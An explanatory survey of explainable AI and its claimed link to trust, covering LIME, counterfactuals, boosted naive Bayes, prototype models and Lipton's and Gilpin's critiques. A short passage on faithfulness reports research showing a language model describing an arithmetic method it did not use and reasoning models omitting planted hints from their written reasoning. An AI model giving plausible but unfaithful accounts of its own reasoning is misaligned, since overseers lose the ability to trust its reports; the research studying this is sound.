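# Explainability and trust in AI: the proposed links and the unsettled meaning of trust

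## What an explanation of an AI system is, and the words used for depending on one

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them. Researchers worked on the problem for the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, largely dropped it, and returned to it in the 2010s, when systems that learn from data spread into lending, medicine and the courts. Many of them hoped to win users' trust. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of findings about explanation from philosophy and psychology, Miller (2018) describes a "running hypothesis" in the field that if developers build more transparent or explainable systems, users will understand them better and therefore trust them.

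"Explanation" covers several quite different things, some of which have little to do with how a system reached its output. "Trust" can mean a feeling or a way of behaving, and people easily confuse both with the quality of the system.

### Trained classifiers and why they can be hard to read

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. It might label an email as spam or not spam, or a patient as having the flu or not. Programmers can write the sorting rules by hand. MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, worked that way, and it could list the rules that had led to a diagnosis. A trained classifier gets its rules from data instead. Its developers collect many cases with known answers, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs mostly agree with those answers. The developers then test it on cases left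 out of training. No one decides what a particular parameter should stand for.

A person can follow how a model with a handful of parameters reaches its result, but large networks are much harder to follow. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, cite ResNet, a popular image classifier that has about 50 million parameters and carries out some ten billion arithmetic operations to label a single picture. An engineer can print out every one of those numbers and still not know why the picture got its label. The same is true of language models, which produce text. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges that it does not understand how they do most of what they do.

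Researchers call a system of this sort a black box. Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for anyone to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again, is a black box because it is secret. Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that people could understand the formula if the company published it.

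Rudin compares COMPAS with a trained model that fits in a few lines. The model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or if the person has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. An algorithm selected these rules from data, though they look like a person's rule of thumb. The model's error rates on records from Broward County, Florida, were similar to those of COMPAS, which takes in more than 130 factors. A defendant can work through such a model by hand and needs no separate explanation.

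In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) defines a model as transparent in the strictest sense if a person can go through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Size matters more here than the type of model. A rule list with thousands of entries may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

Interpretability, the usual word for what the short model has, is the degree to which a person can understand how a model works or what it did. Explainability is a system's capacity to give reasons for its outputs. Gilpin and colleagues insist that the two differ, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use the words interchangeably, as do many others, so readers can't reliably tell what an author means from the word alone.

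### Four kinds of explanation

When nobody can read the model itself, a separate procedure can produce a post-hoc explanation, meaning one made after the output. It may consist of feature weights, examples or a counterfactual. Language models also give reasons in ordinary prose.

A feature-weight explanation lists the parts of the input that counted for or against the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, illustrate it with a model that predicts flu. The doctor sees a short list in which "sneeze" and "headache" count towards flu and "no fatigue" counts against it. Their method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the case, each with some of the features removed, and runs the opaque model on all of them. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs, using only a few features and giving more importance to the copies that most resemble the original. The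 weights in that sum are the explanation. Because the sum approximates the opaque model only for cases similar to this patient's, the weights may differ for another patient.

For an image, an explanation can be a map that highlights the regions that mattered to the system's output. Such maps can leave out a great deal. In an example from Rudin, the map supporting the label "Siberian husky" for a photograph of a dog looks much the same as the map supporting "transverse flute".

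An example-based explanation shows similar cases. In Lipton's example, a model classifies a tumour as malignant because it represents the tumour in much the same way as certain others. A program can find these others by comparing the numbers the network computes internally for each image and choosing the closest matches. The doctor can then compare the new case with a few earlier ones, but she has to work out for herself how they are alike.

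A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a bank that turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells the applicant that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The bank can find this out without looking inside the model, by rerunning it on altered inputs, with everything else held constant, until the output changes. Several counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, and the smallest change is not always the most useful to know, since some things about a person cannot change. Wachter and colleagues want the applicant to be able to understand the decision, contest it, or do better next time, all of which are possible without a higher opinion of the bank's software.

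Language models can write explanations for their answers. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen, describes systems that produce an answer and then justify it, and others that write the explanation first and use it to produce the answer. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes intermediate steps before its answer, so the steps are not post hoc in the sense of coming afterwards. But the model generates the steps as text, just as it generates the answer, and writing them first does not guarantee that they describe the computation behind the answer.

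All four are far shorter than a full record of what the machine did, which suits their readers. Miller's survey found that people rarely want the complete cause of an event. They ask why one thing happened instead of another and are content with one or two causes selected from many, though selecting causes can introduce errors.

### Faithfulness

Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. They found computations running in parallel, one arriving at the rough size of the sum and another at its exact last digit, which together give 95. Asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the method that children learn at school, in which one adds the units and carries the one. That is a perfectly good way to add 36 and 59, and a reader would have no reason to doubt it. As an account of where this particular 95 came from, it is wrong. (Anthropic's own account is incomplete too: the company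 says that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short inputs.)

The schoolbook answer lacks faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg define as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and consider it dangerous to confuse the two. A judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction about reoffending will mistake it for the real reason for the prediction, which may be worse than having no explanation.

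An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model works. Rudin imagines a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history alone. Because both are correlated with race in the data, a second model built to imitate the first could use race instead and still match its predictions most of the time. The resulting explanation would be that a person is likely to be arrested because they are black, which would fit the predictions but be false, since the original model does not use race. Rudin suspects that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it accused COMPAS of depending on race.

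An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random meaningful words whenever its output is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions using the highlights, but would learn nothing true from them about how the system works. Sun therefore treats utility, or whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals, as something to measure separately from faithfulness and plausibility.

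Complete faithfulness is not a realistic demand. Gilpin and colleagues, who call a similar property "completeness", observe that disclosing all of a network's parameters and operations would explain it perfectly but help nobody. Any shorter account leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs, instead of treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question.

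It is hard to measure how faithfully an explanation reflects a model's reasoning, because there is no independent record of that reasoning to compare it with. Researchers use indirect tests, such as deleting the words that an explanation ranks highest and seeing whether the output changes. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, planted hints in multiple-choice questions for 12 reasoning models. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. In Sun's thesis, training a language model to do better on one measure of faithfulness did not consistently improve its results on others. This suggests caution about relying on any single test, since the tests probably measure different things under the same name.

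### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic tool that one of its doctors thinks is poor. She doesn't trust it, but she follows its recommendations because hospital rules require her to. Someone who only watched her work would see her act on its output every time. The tool may be excellent or terrible regardless of what she thinks of it or how often she follows it.

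Her low opinion concerns trust, the attitude of expecting a system to do what a person wants when something is at stake. This definition goes back to John Lee and Katrina See, who in 2004 described trust in automation as an attitude held under uncertainty and vulnerability. Philosophers often require more, defining trust as reliance "plus some extra factor", a phrase that *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) quotes.

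She is relying on the tool. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whatever one feels about it. It is still reliance if she is only obeying the hospital, because her patients get the treatment that the tool recommended. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on decisions made with AI, allows for this situation, in which a person has little trust in a system but has to rely on it.

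People can also trust a system without relying on it. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, argue that trust makes reliance more likely but does not guarantee it, because workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task also matter. A doctor might think highly of an AI tool but leave it switched off because she trusts her own judgment more. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people who seek health information from language models, cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty affected how much people relied on an AI system but not how much they trusted it. This would be expected if trust is a general impression and people decide case by case whether to rely on a system.

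Trustworthiness is a property of the system. A system is trustworthy if it does what people trust it to do. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) notes that people may trust systems that are not trustworthy and withhold trust from systems that are.

Standards bodies use "trustworthy" more broadly. *Update Opacity* (2026) quotes an international standard that defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, and reports that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, treats explainability as one of the marks of trustworthy AI. Adding explanations therefore makes a system more trustworthy by definition in the OECD's sense, while in the narrower sense, whether it does so has to be investigated.

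An explanation can change the doctor's trust in her tool without changing her reliance on it or its accuracy. Suppose the tool starts to display feature weights, and they look medically sensible. She may trust it more, but the rules still fix her reliance on it, and the tool is as accurate as before. Now suppose the patient's ID number is at the top of the list. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a documented case in which the ID was strongly correlated with the answer in the training data, which would be no use with new patients. Her trust should fall, but she must still follow the tool, and it will improve only if she reports the fault and its developers correct it.

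Ribeiro and colleagues found a comparable fault in a classifier that sorted messages from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94% of the messages held out from its training, which would lead most people to trust it. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. The explanation gave good reason to trust the classifier less and showed its developers what to repair.

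*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, a 2023 survey, reports that many studies assume, openly or tacitly, that explainability increases trust. Kästner and colleagues named this assumption the explainability-trust hypothesis in 2021. Lipton had already asked in 2016 what "trust" was supposed to mean in such claims.

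## The first proposals that explanation leads to trust

As examples of the claim, Lipton cited a four-page 1998 conference paper about making a hard-to-read statistical model readable again and a 2015 doctoral thesis. Ribeiro and colleagues published their paper on LIME in 2016, the same year as Lipton's. The LIME paper and the two works Lipton cited each offer a method for showing people how a model arrives at its outputs, but only the LIME paper reports what people said when asked whether they trusted the model.

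### Weights of evidence for knee surgery

By the late 1990s, statisticians knew that many simple classifiers together often predict better than one. Boosting builds such a group by training a classifier, giving extra weight to the cases it got wrong, training another on the reweighted cases, and repeating this for a fixed number of rounds. All the classifiers then vote on each new case. But nobody can follow the vote, a problem that Ridgeway, Madigan and colleagues (1998) set out to solve in *Interpretable Boosted Naïve Bayes Classification*. In the slides for their talk, they note that AdaBoost, a standard boosting procedure, "destroys interpretability". They define an interpretable model as one that "exposes its reasoning process in a way that a person could understand".

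Their simple classifier was naive Bayes, and their main example was a clinic that sees patients with knee complaints. Let Y = 1 mean that a patient needs surgery and Y = 0 that she does not, and let X₁, X₂ and so on stand for the findings, such as whether the knee locks or is unstable. The classifier uses the share of patients who need surgery and how common each finding is among those who do and those who don't, which anyone can get by counting records. It is called "naive" because it assumes that, within each group, the findings are independent, so the probability of seeing them all together is the product of their separate probabilities. This assumption rarely holds for symptoms, but the method often works well anyway.

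Logarithms turn the product into a sum. Dividing the probability of surgery by the probability of no surgery gives the odds, and the logarithm of the odds is

log [P(Y=1 | X) / P(Y=0 | X)] = w₀ + w₁(X₁) + w₂(X₂) + …

w₀ is the log-odds of surgery before the doctor knows anything about this patient. Each of the other terms, wⱼ(Xⱼ) = log [P(Xⱼ | Y=1) / P(Xⱼ | Y=0)], is a weight of evidence. If 40% of surgical patients have an unstable knee and 20% of the others do, the ratio is 2 and the weight is its logarithm, 0.69. A finding equally common in both groups has a weight of zero, and one more common among patients who don't need surgery has a negative weight.

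Boosting produces many such classifiers, one for each round t, and each gives its own probability of surgery, Pₜ. AdaBoost combines them by a formula that, in log-odds, comes to

Σₜ log(1/βₜ) × (2Pₜ − 1)

where βₜ is a number below 1 that gets smaller as the classifier's error rate falls, so that better classifiers count for more. The difficulty lies in Pₜ. If xₜ is the sum of the weights in round t, then Pₜ = 1/(1 + e^(−xₜ)), which is an S-shaped curve. How much one finding changes Pₜ therefore depends on all the patient's other findings, and the doctor can't tell how much the locking knee contributed to the vote.

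Ridgeway and colleagues replaced the curve with a straight line. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve near a chosen point by a sum of powers, gives

1/(1 + e^(−x)) = 1/2 + x/4 − x³/48 + …

With only the first two terms, 2Pₜ − 1 is about xₜ/2, and the vote becomes Σₜ αₜxₜ, where αₜ is short for ½ log(1/βₜ). Every xₜ is itself a sum with one weight for each finding, so it is possible to regroup the terms by finding instead of by round. The boosted weight of evidence for finding j is then

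Σₜ αₜ wⱼₜ(Xⱼ)

The same regrouping gives a single boosted prior. However many rounds of boosting there were, the doctor is back to one number per finding.

The line follows the curve closely only where a classifier is fairly undecided. At x = 1 the true probability is 73% and the line gives 75%, but at x = 2 the true probability is 88% and the line gives 100%. In practice this had little effect on accuracy. On the knee data, naive Bayes misclassified 14.0% of cases, AdaBoost 13.8% and the approximation 13.4%. On four other data sets (diabetes, credit approval, heart disease and breast tumours), the approximation and AdaBoost had the same error rate to a tenth of a percentage point. The knee figures are weak evidence that boosting improves accuracy, since in a test group of 33 patients the gap between 14.0% and 13.4% is a fifth of a patient. They do suggest that making the boosted model readable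 did not reduce its accuracy.

The doctor sees the result as a balance sheet. For a 50-year-old woman whose knee locks and feels unstable, it looks like this:

| Finding | Weight |
|---|---|
| The knee locks | +172 |
| The knee feels unstable | +88 |
| The inner side of the joint is tender | +49 |
| The patient is a woman | +8 |
| **Sum in favour of surgery** | **+317** |
| There is no fluid in the joint | −62 |
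| McMurray's test, for torn cartilage, is negative | −38 |
| The patient is 50 | −12 |
| Prior, before any findings | −10 |
| **Sum against surgery** | **−122** |

The balance is +195. The weights are log-odds multiplied by 100, so the log-odds are 1.95, the odds are about seven to one, and the probability of surgery is 1/(1 + e^(−1.95)), or 88%.

The formula for that last step comes from *Statistical Analysis of Clinical Variables to Predict the Outcome of Surgical Intervention*, a companion paper for clinicians by O'Kane, Ridgeway and Madigan. The paper also gives the weights for findings that this patient does not have. For example, a knee that does not lock scores −6. If the patient were wrong about the locking, her total would drop from +195 to +17 and the probability of surgery to 54%, so a doctor reading the sheet would know to check the locking again.

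She could also compare the weights with what she knows about knees. Looseness of the ligament on the inner side of the knee counts heavily against surgery, at −140. O'Kane and colleagues find this sensible, because the likely cause is a sprain that doctors generally treat without an operation. Looseness of the anterior cruciate ligament has the largest weight, +298. They attribute this partly to their clinic, where two of the three providers were surgeons and some patients had torn that ligament. They expect a clinic without surgeons to get different weights from its own records.

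O'Kane and colleagues recommend the weights as useful because knowing how far a symptom counts for or against a diagnosis is "critical to the utility of any medical decision ...". Neither their paper nor the conference slides mention trust. The researchers trained the model on the records of 66 patients and predicted the outcome for another 33 with 87% accuracy. They did not test the balance sheet with doctors, so the work contains no evidence about whether doctors understood it, believed it or acted on it.

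The method remained in use. Viaene, Derrig and Dedene (2004), in *A case study of applying boosting naive Bayes to claim fraud diagnosis*, applied the boosted weights to insurance claims and praised their "explanatory power". Ridgeway (2025), in the lecture notes *L2 Naïve Bayes Classifier*, still teaches the balance sheet, now with data on reoffending. Terner, Petersen and Wang (2025), in *Discriminative classification with generative features*, keep the same log-ratios but estimate each one's weight from the data, whereas naive Bayes weights them all equally.

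### Prototypes, and the trust of experts

Kim (2015) mentions trust on the first page of her thesis, *Interactive and Interpretable Machine Learning Models for Human Machine Collaboration*. She was concerned with work such as medicine and emergency response, where a wrong decision can kill someone. She writes that systems for such work "must be transparent to earn experts' trust and be adopted in their workflow".

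Kim proposed explaining by example. She cites research on experienced firefighters, who size up a new fire by matching it to a typical case they know how to handle. Her program, the Bayesian Case Model, sorts cases into groups that are not defined in advance, and describes each group by a prototype and a subspace. The prototype is a real case from the data that best represents the group, and the subspace is the set of features that matter for belonging to it. In a collection of recipes, the program found a group with the prototype "Generic chili recipe" and the subspace beer, chili powder and tomato. The prototype also contains garlic, onion and salt, but a recipe doesn't need these to count as chili.

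The program assumes a particular story about how the data arose and then works backwards to the groups that best fit it. In the story, each group gets a prototype, drawn at random from the cases, and each feature is switched on or off for that group. The group then assigns a score g to every value v that a feature could take:

g(v) = λ(1 + c) if the feature is on and v is the prototype's value; otherwise g(v) = λ

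The constants λ and c determine how closely members of the group match the prototype. Kim illustrates the model with cartoon faces, setting λ to 1 and c to 50. Suppose colour has three possible values and is switched on for a group whose prototype is green. Green then scores 51 and the other colours 1 each, so on average 51 out of 53 members, or 96%, will be green. If colour is switched off, the three colours score the same and the prototype's colour has no effect.

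A single case can also draw on several groups. In Kim's example, a film-goer's taste in horror films follows one prototype and their taste in action films follows another. The program finds the groups by Gibbs sampling, which starts from random guesses and repeatedly redraws each unknown based on the current values of the others. It infers the groups, their prototypes and their subspaces together, so the prototypes are part of the model rather than post-hoc explanations of it. Readability again seems to have come with little loss of accuracy. With 70 samples per digit, the model classified handwritten digits with 77% accuracy, compared with 76% for a standard method, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), on the full data set.

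To find out whether people understood the groups, Kim asked 24 participants to read a recipe's ingredients, without its name, and decide which of four to six groups it belonged to. Half the questions showed the ingredients of each group's prototype, and the other half showed each group's most probable ingredients according to LDA. Kim kept the lists equally long and reran LDA until its groups were recognisable, to avoid putting LDA at a disadvantage. Over 384 questions, participants chose the right group 85.9% of the time with prototypes and 71.3% of the time with LDA, a difference that chance is very unlikely to explain (p < 0.001). They took about 32 seconds per question with both methods.

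Participants sorted better with the prototypes, but Kim found no statistically significant difference in stated preference. She did not ask about trust, and someone sorting recipes in an experiment has little reason to worry about a wrong answer. The study also compared two kinds of explanation, so it can't show what would have happened without an explanation. Since Kim left the subspaces off the display, the better scores were due to the examples alone.

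A later chapter describes an interactive version in which users can replace a prototype or change which features matter. Twelve programming teachers explored student homework with this tool and with a version that only let them ask for a new grouping. They preferred the interactive tool and found it more helpful. One survey item, about whether they had relied more on the interactive tool, was close to a question about trust. The answers leaned towards that tool, but the result was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.085). Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because both tools showed prototypes and differed in how much control they gave the teachers. One teacher reported fewer insights with the less interactive tool but felt surer of them.

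Kim relies on other people's research for the link between transparency and trust. In the chapter on the interactive model, she writes that transparency "has been identified as a major factor in establishing user trust", and cites two studies. One of them, *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents* (2008), examined test users of CALO, a complex software assistant. In its summary, Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton remark that researchers had done little work on what influences trust in such systems, and warn that few people will adopt them without trust. Elsewhere Kim cites a 2003 evaluation by Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey, in which people became more confident in a solution when they saw a similar case than when they saw the solution alone or with the rule behind it. If that is right, being an explanation is not enough to raise confidence, since the rule was an explanation too.

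### LIME and the wolf in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues, whose paper has the word "trust" in its title, distinguish two meanings of the word. Trusting a prediction means believing it "sufficiently to take some action based on it", as a doctor must when deciding whether to treat a patient for flu. Trusting a model means expecting it "to behave in reasonable ways if deployed", as a hospital must when deciding whether to buy the software. They assert that both kinds of trust depend directly on how well the person understands the model's behaviour, and that users who do not trust a model or a prediction "will not use it".

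LIME addresses the doctor's question. The weighted sum that it fits to altered copies of a case is the simple model g that makes the following as small as possible:

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L measures how badly g approximates the opaque model f. To compute L, the program takes the gap between the two models' outputs for each altered copy, squares it, multiplies it by a weight π and adds up the results. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original case, so copies that differ a lot from the original hardly count. σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows. Ω is a penalty for complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite if g uses more than a chosen number of words, which keeps the explanation short.

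Ridgeway and colleagues had also replaced a complicated model with a sum, but the same sum applied to every patient, and a clinic could use it instead of the original model. LIME fits a new sum for each case and leaves the opaque model to make the predictions. This makes LIME far more widely applicable, but its faithfulness is less certain. When the opaque model behaves irregularly even among very similar cases, no simple sum will describe it well. Some patterns can't be shown at all. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", for example, highlighting parts of the picture can't reveal that the overall colour was the reason.

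To address the hospital's question, Ribeiro and colleagues add a procedure that picks a small set of cases to examine. It gives priority to cases whose explanations feature words that matter across many predictions, and avoids cases that would repeat what the others show. They then asked people recruited online to choose between two of the classifiers that sort messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier trained on the original messages scored 94.0% on the standard test but only 57.3% on a new collection of websites. The one trained on a cleaned-up version of the data scored 88.6% on the test and 69.0% on the websites. Test scores alone would have led people to the worse classifier, but with explanations, most picked the better one. No group saw the messages without explanations, so the experiment does not show how well people could have chosen from the messages alone.

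In another experiment, online workers with no training in machine learning removed misleading words from the classifier. After three rounds of about 3.6 minutes each, it did much better on the websites. Participants in both experiments judged or repaired a model, but they were not asked how much they trusted it. In a further set of tests, Ribeiro and colleagues used a program to simulate a user's "trust". They marked a quarter of the features as untrustworthy, and the simulated user rejected any prediction that, according to its LIME explanation, would change without them. This is a reasonable way to check whether an explanation contains the information a careful person would need, but it can't show what a real person would do with that information.

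Ribeiro and colleagues did ask people about trust in one experiment. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The participants, 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct. The two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without any. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which highlighted the snow, and answered again.

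Before the explanations, 10 of the 27 participants trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. At least seven people stopped trusting a classifier that did not deserve their trust. The study is small, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge, and no comparison group saw the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may explain part of the change. But the shift in what people noticed is large and fits the shift in trust, since learning that a wolf detector relies on snow is a reason to trust it less.

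In the same paper, Ribeiro and colleagues also expect explanations to raise trust. In one example, an image classifier labels an acoustic guitar as electric, and LIME shows that it relied on the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have. They write that this kind of explanation "enhances trust in the classifier" even though the answer is wrong, because the mistake is reasonable. They may well be right, but they did not ask anyone whether the explanation raised their trust.

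Later papers sometimes kept only the more optimistic half. *Interpretable Question Answering on Knowledge Bases and Text* (2019) cites Ribeiro and colleagues for the view that interpretability should aim at "increasing users' trust". Yet it modelled its own study on an experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues that tested whether explanations helped people tell a better model from a worse one. They showed people explanations from two image classifiers, on pictures that both had labelled correctly, and asked which classifier was more reliable. An explanation method succeeded if people identified the better classifier, so a method that made them trust both more, but equally, would have failed.

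### The argument, premise by premise

With its steps written out, the early case for explanation runs as follows:

1. Explaining a system to people helps them understand it. *Tested by Kim and by Ribeiro and colleagues.*
2. People who understand a system better trust it more. *Tested once, by Ribeiro and colleagues, on a bad classifier, where trust fell.*
3. People who trust a system more are more likely to use it. *Not tested in any of the three works.*

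If all three are true, explaining a system will lead more people to use it. Ribeiro and colleagues assert something close to the whole chain. Kim's remark about earning experts' trust and being adopted covers the last two steps, and her experiments concern the first. Ridgeway and colleagues built a model that a person could understand, and O'Kane and colleagues connected that kind of understandability to usefulness in the clinic without including trust as a step.

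The evidence that explanations help people understand is fairly good, within limits. Kim's participants could apply the groupings more accurately, and twice as many of the graduate students spotted the snow after seeing the explanations as before. The two results differ, since someone can learn to sort recipes as a program does without knowing how the program does it. Both depended on explanations that suited the task. In Kim's comparison, people did noticeably worse with LDA's lists of ingredients, which were also explanations of a sort.

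The weak step in the argument is the one from understanding to trust, and the husky experiment is evidence against it as stated. Understanding rose and trust fell, with good reason, because people had come to understand a fault. The premise could be restricted to systems that work well, but none of the three works measured trust in a good system before and after an explanation. It could also be replaced with the claim that understanding helps people judge whether to trust a system, which fits the experiment much better. The conclusion then changes too, because people who understand a poor system will presumably use it less. Researchers who wanted explanations to promote the adoption of AI needed the original premise, and many took it for granted for years. *Explaining Predictions from Tree-based Boosting Ensembles* (2019) lists the effect of explanations on users' trust as something to evaluate,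 but carries out only the other two items on its list, which are about producing explanations and letting users change a prediction. Other researchers eventually tested the effect on trust, with mixed results.

Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier findings that explanations made people more willing to accept film recommendations and other automated advice. Accepting a recommendation is a kind of reliance, so these findings are relevant to whether explanation leads to use, but they don't show whether trust led people to accept the advice. A person might accept a suggestion because the explanation mentions a director she likes, without changing her opinion of the software. None of the three works studied people who were free to choose whether to use a system. Kim's teachers used the tool they were assigned, and the graduate students never had to rely on the wolf detector.

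## What the early literature left undefined about trust

Researchers must define trust before they can test whether understanding a system makes people trust it. Kim wrote of earning experts' trust but did not define the word, and Ridgeway and colleagues did not use it in their slides. Lipton cites both works as proposals to create trust through interpretability, then asks, "But what is trust?" He considers several definitions without choosing one. Whether an explanation is useful depends on which definition a researcher has in mind.

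He starts with the scores developers usually use to grade their models, which require only the model's predictions and the right answers. People also ask for interpretations, which suggests that they care about something the scores leave out. For example, an employer wants a hiring algorithm to find productive staff and to behave ethically and legally, but developers can't easily turn ethics or legality into a number for the algorithm to maximise.

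### What Lipton thought trust might be

If trust is simply confidence that a model will perform well, Lipton argues, then a sufficiently accurate model is demonstrably trustworthy and interpretability "would serve no purpose". For example, a hospital that wants to know how often a flu model is right would need to count its correct diagnoses, because a list of symptoms and their weights doesn't show how often the model is right.

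This is hard to fault if the measured accuracy is the accuracy people care about, but it may not be. Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier scored 94% on held-out messages but only 57% on new websites. Lipton also moves from trust to trustworthiness without saying so, although people may not believe a demonstration that a model is accurate. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (Knowles, Richards and Kroeger, 2022), a literature review, cites experimental evidence that people trusted a model more when they saw for themselves that it was accurate, but that a high stated accuracy generally did not persuade them. Even so, a track record did persuade them, and a developer can supply one without explaining the model.

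Trust might instead be a feeling. Lipton imagines someone who is more at ease with a model she understands well, even if the understanding serves no obvious purpose. Explanations plausibly produce trust in this sense, but it is less clear why that would be desirable, since an explanation can reassure people without being true. Lipton warns that developers who optimise explanations to "placate subjective demands" may, deliberately or not, produce plausible ones that mislead. He compares these to the explanations of admissions officers who attributed their decisions to applicants' "leadership" or "originality" when, according to journalists and social scientists, the real reason was often racial or gender discrimination. He also worries that developers of medical models who give up accuracy for transparency only to win doctors' trust may be giving in to the profession's bias against new methods,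 to the detriment of patients.

When a model's training objective differs from what people want from it, trust might mean confidence that the model will serve their real aims once it is in use. Lipton mentions a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. This pattern was real in the data because hospitals had treated these patients more aggressively. But if a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would get less of the treatment that had kept them alive. Measuring the model's accuracy on past patients would not reveal this danger. A doctor who saw asthma listed as a reason for low risk would have a good chance of noticing the problem, and would then trust the model less.

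Lipton's main example is a model that forecasts crime rates to help a police force decide where to send officers. People may trust its forecasts to be accurate without trusting it to account for racial bias in the training data or for its own part in over-policing some neighbourhoods. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but police have patrolled one more heavily and so recorded more offences there. The model will predict more offences in that neighbourhood, and the force will send more officers, who will record still more. The new records will seem to confirm the forecast, and an accuracy score can't expose the problem because those records have the same bias as the ones used to make the forecast. An explanation might show that the model depends heavily on past arrests, but readers would also need to know how police came to make those arrests to see what was wrong.

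Finally, trusting a model might mean being comfortable handing control to it. Here it matters which cases the model gets wrong, not just how many. Suppose a doctor and two models each diagnose the same 100 patients, and each get 90 right. Model A is wrong about the same ten patients as the doctor, so the hospital loses nothing by letting it decide, and Lipton would call it trustworthy in this sense. Model B is just as accurate, but it is wrong about ten patients the doctor diagnosed correctly. The hospital has a reason to keep the doctor involved, since she could catch some of model B's mistakes.

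A model could pass this test by reproducing human prejudices exactly, since it would then make the same mistakes people do. The hospital could also run the test without explanations, by comparing the doctor's mistakes with the model's, patient by patient. The case for explanation is therefore strongest when trust means confidence that a model will serve people's real aims, where accuracy scores are least informative. But explanations help there by exposing faults, so they will often lower trust.

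Lipton advises anyone who makes a claim about interpretability to choose a specific definition first. For post-hoc explanations, he also wants researchers to state an objective and give evidence that the explanation achieves it. A researcher whose objective is trust would have to define trust too.

### The uses of "trust" in *Explaining Explanations*

Two years later, Gilpin and colleagues opened their survey by observing a "general mistrust" of automated decisions. Their grounds include ProPublica's disputed finding that COMPAS was racially biased, and the discovery that an imperceptible change to an image can make a network label it as something else. They argue that interpretability alone is not enough for people to trust black-box methods, and that "we need *explainability*". By this they mean models that can summarise the reasons for a network's behaviour, gain users' trust, or produce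 insights about the causes of decisions.

This definition makes the claim partly circular, because a model can count as explainable by gaining users' trust. A model that gained trust through a friendly interface might also qualify. Another problem for the argument is that the grounds for mistrust are faults in the systems. An explanation may help an engineer find and repair a fault, but a user who learns that imperceptible changes can fool a network has no reason yet to trust it more.

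Gilpin and colleagues define a good explanation more carefully. It should be interpretable, which depends on the reader's knowledge and biases, and complete, meaning that it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in many situations. Because the two are hard to combine, they want systems to offer more detailed descriptions to those who can use them. They also want researchers to judge a method by how well it performs across the whole range, from the most interpretable explanation to the most complete.

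In the same passage, they call it "fundamentally unethical" to win trust for a complicated system by simplifying its description when users can't understand the description's limits. They consider it worse to optimise the explanation to hide the system's undesirable attributes. A user might then "justifiably" draw dangerous conclusions, having no way of knowing what the description leaves out.

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes descriptive from persuasive explanations. A descriptive explanation is as faithful to the model as its format allows. If the format is a decision tree with fewer than ten levels, for example, the descriptive explanation is the tree of that size that best matches the model. A persuasive explanation gives up some faithfulness to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or abilities. Herman counts user trust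 as a persuasive goal because it depends on how people think and what they like. Herman counts understanding as one too, so even shortening an explanation to make it easier to follow is a step towards persuasion.

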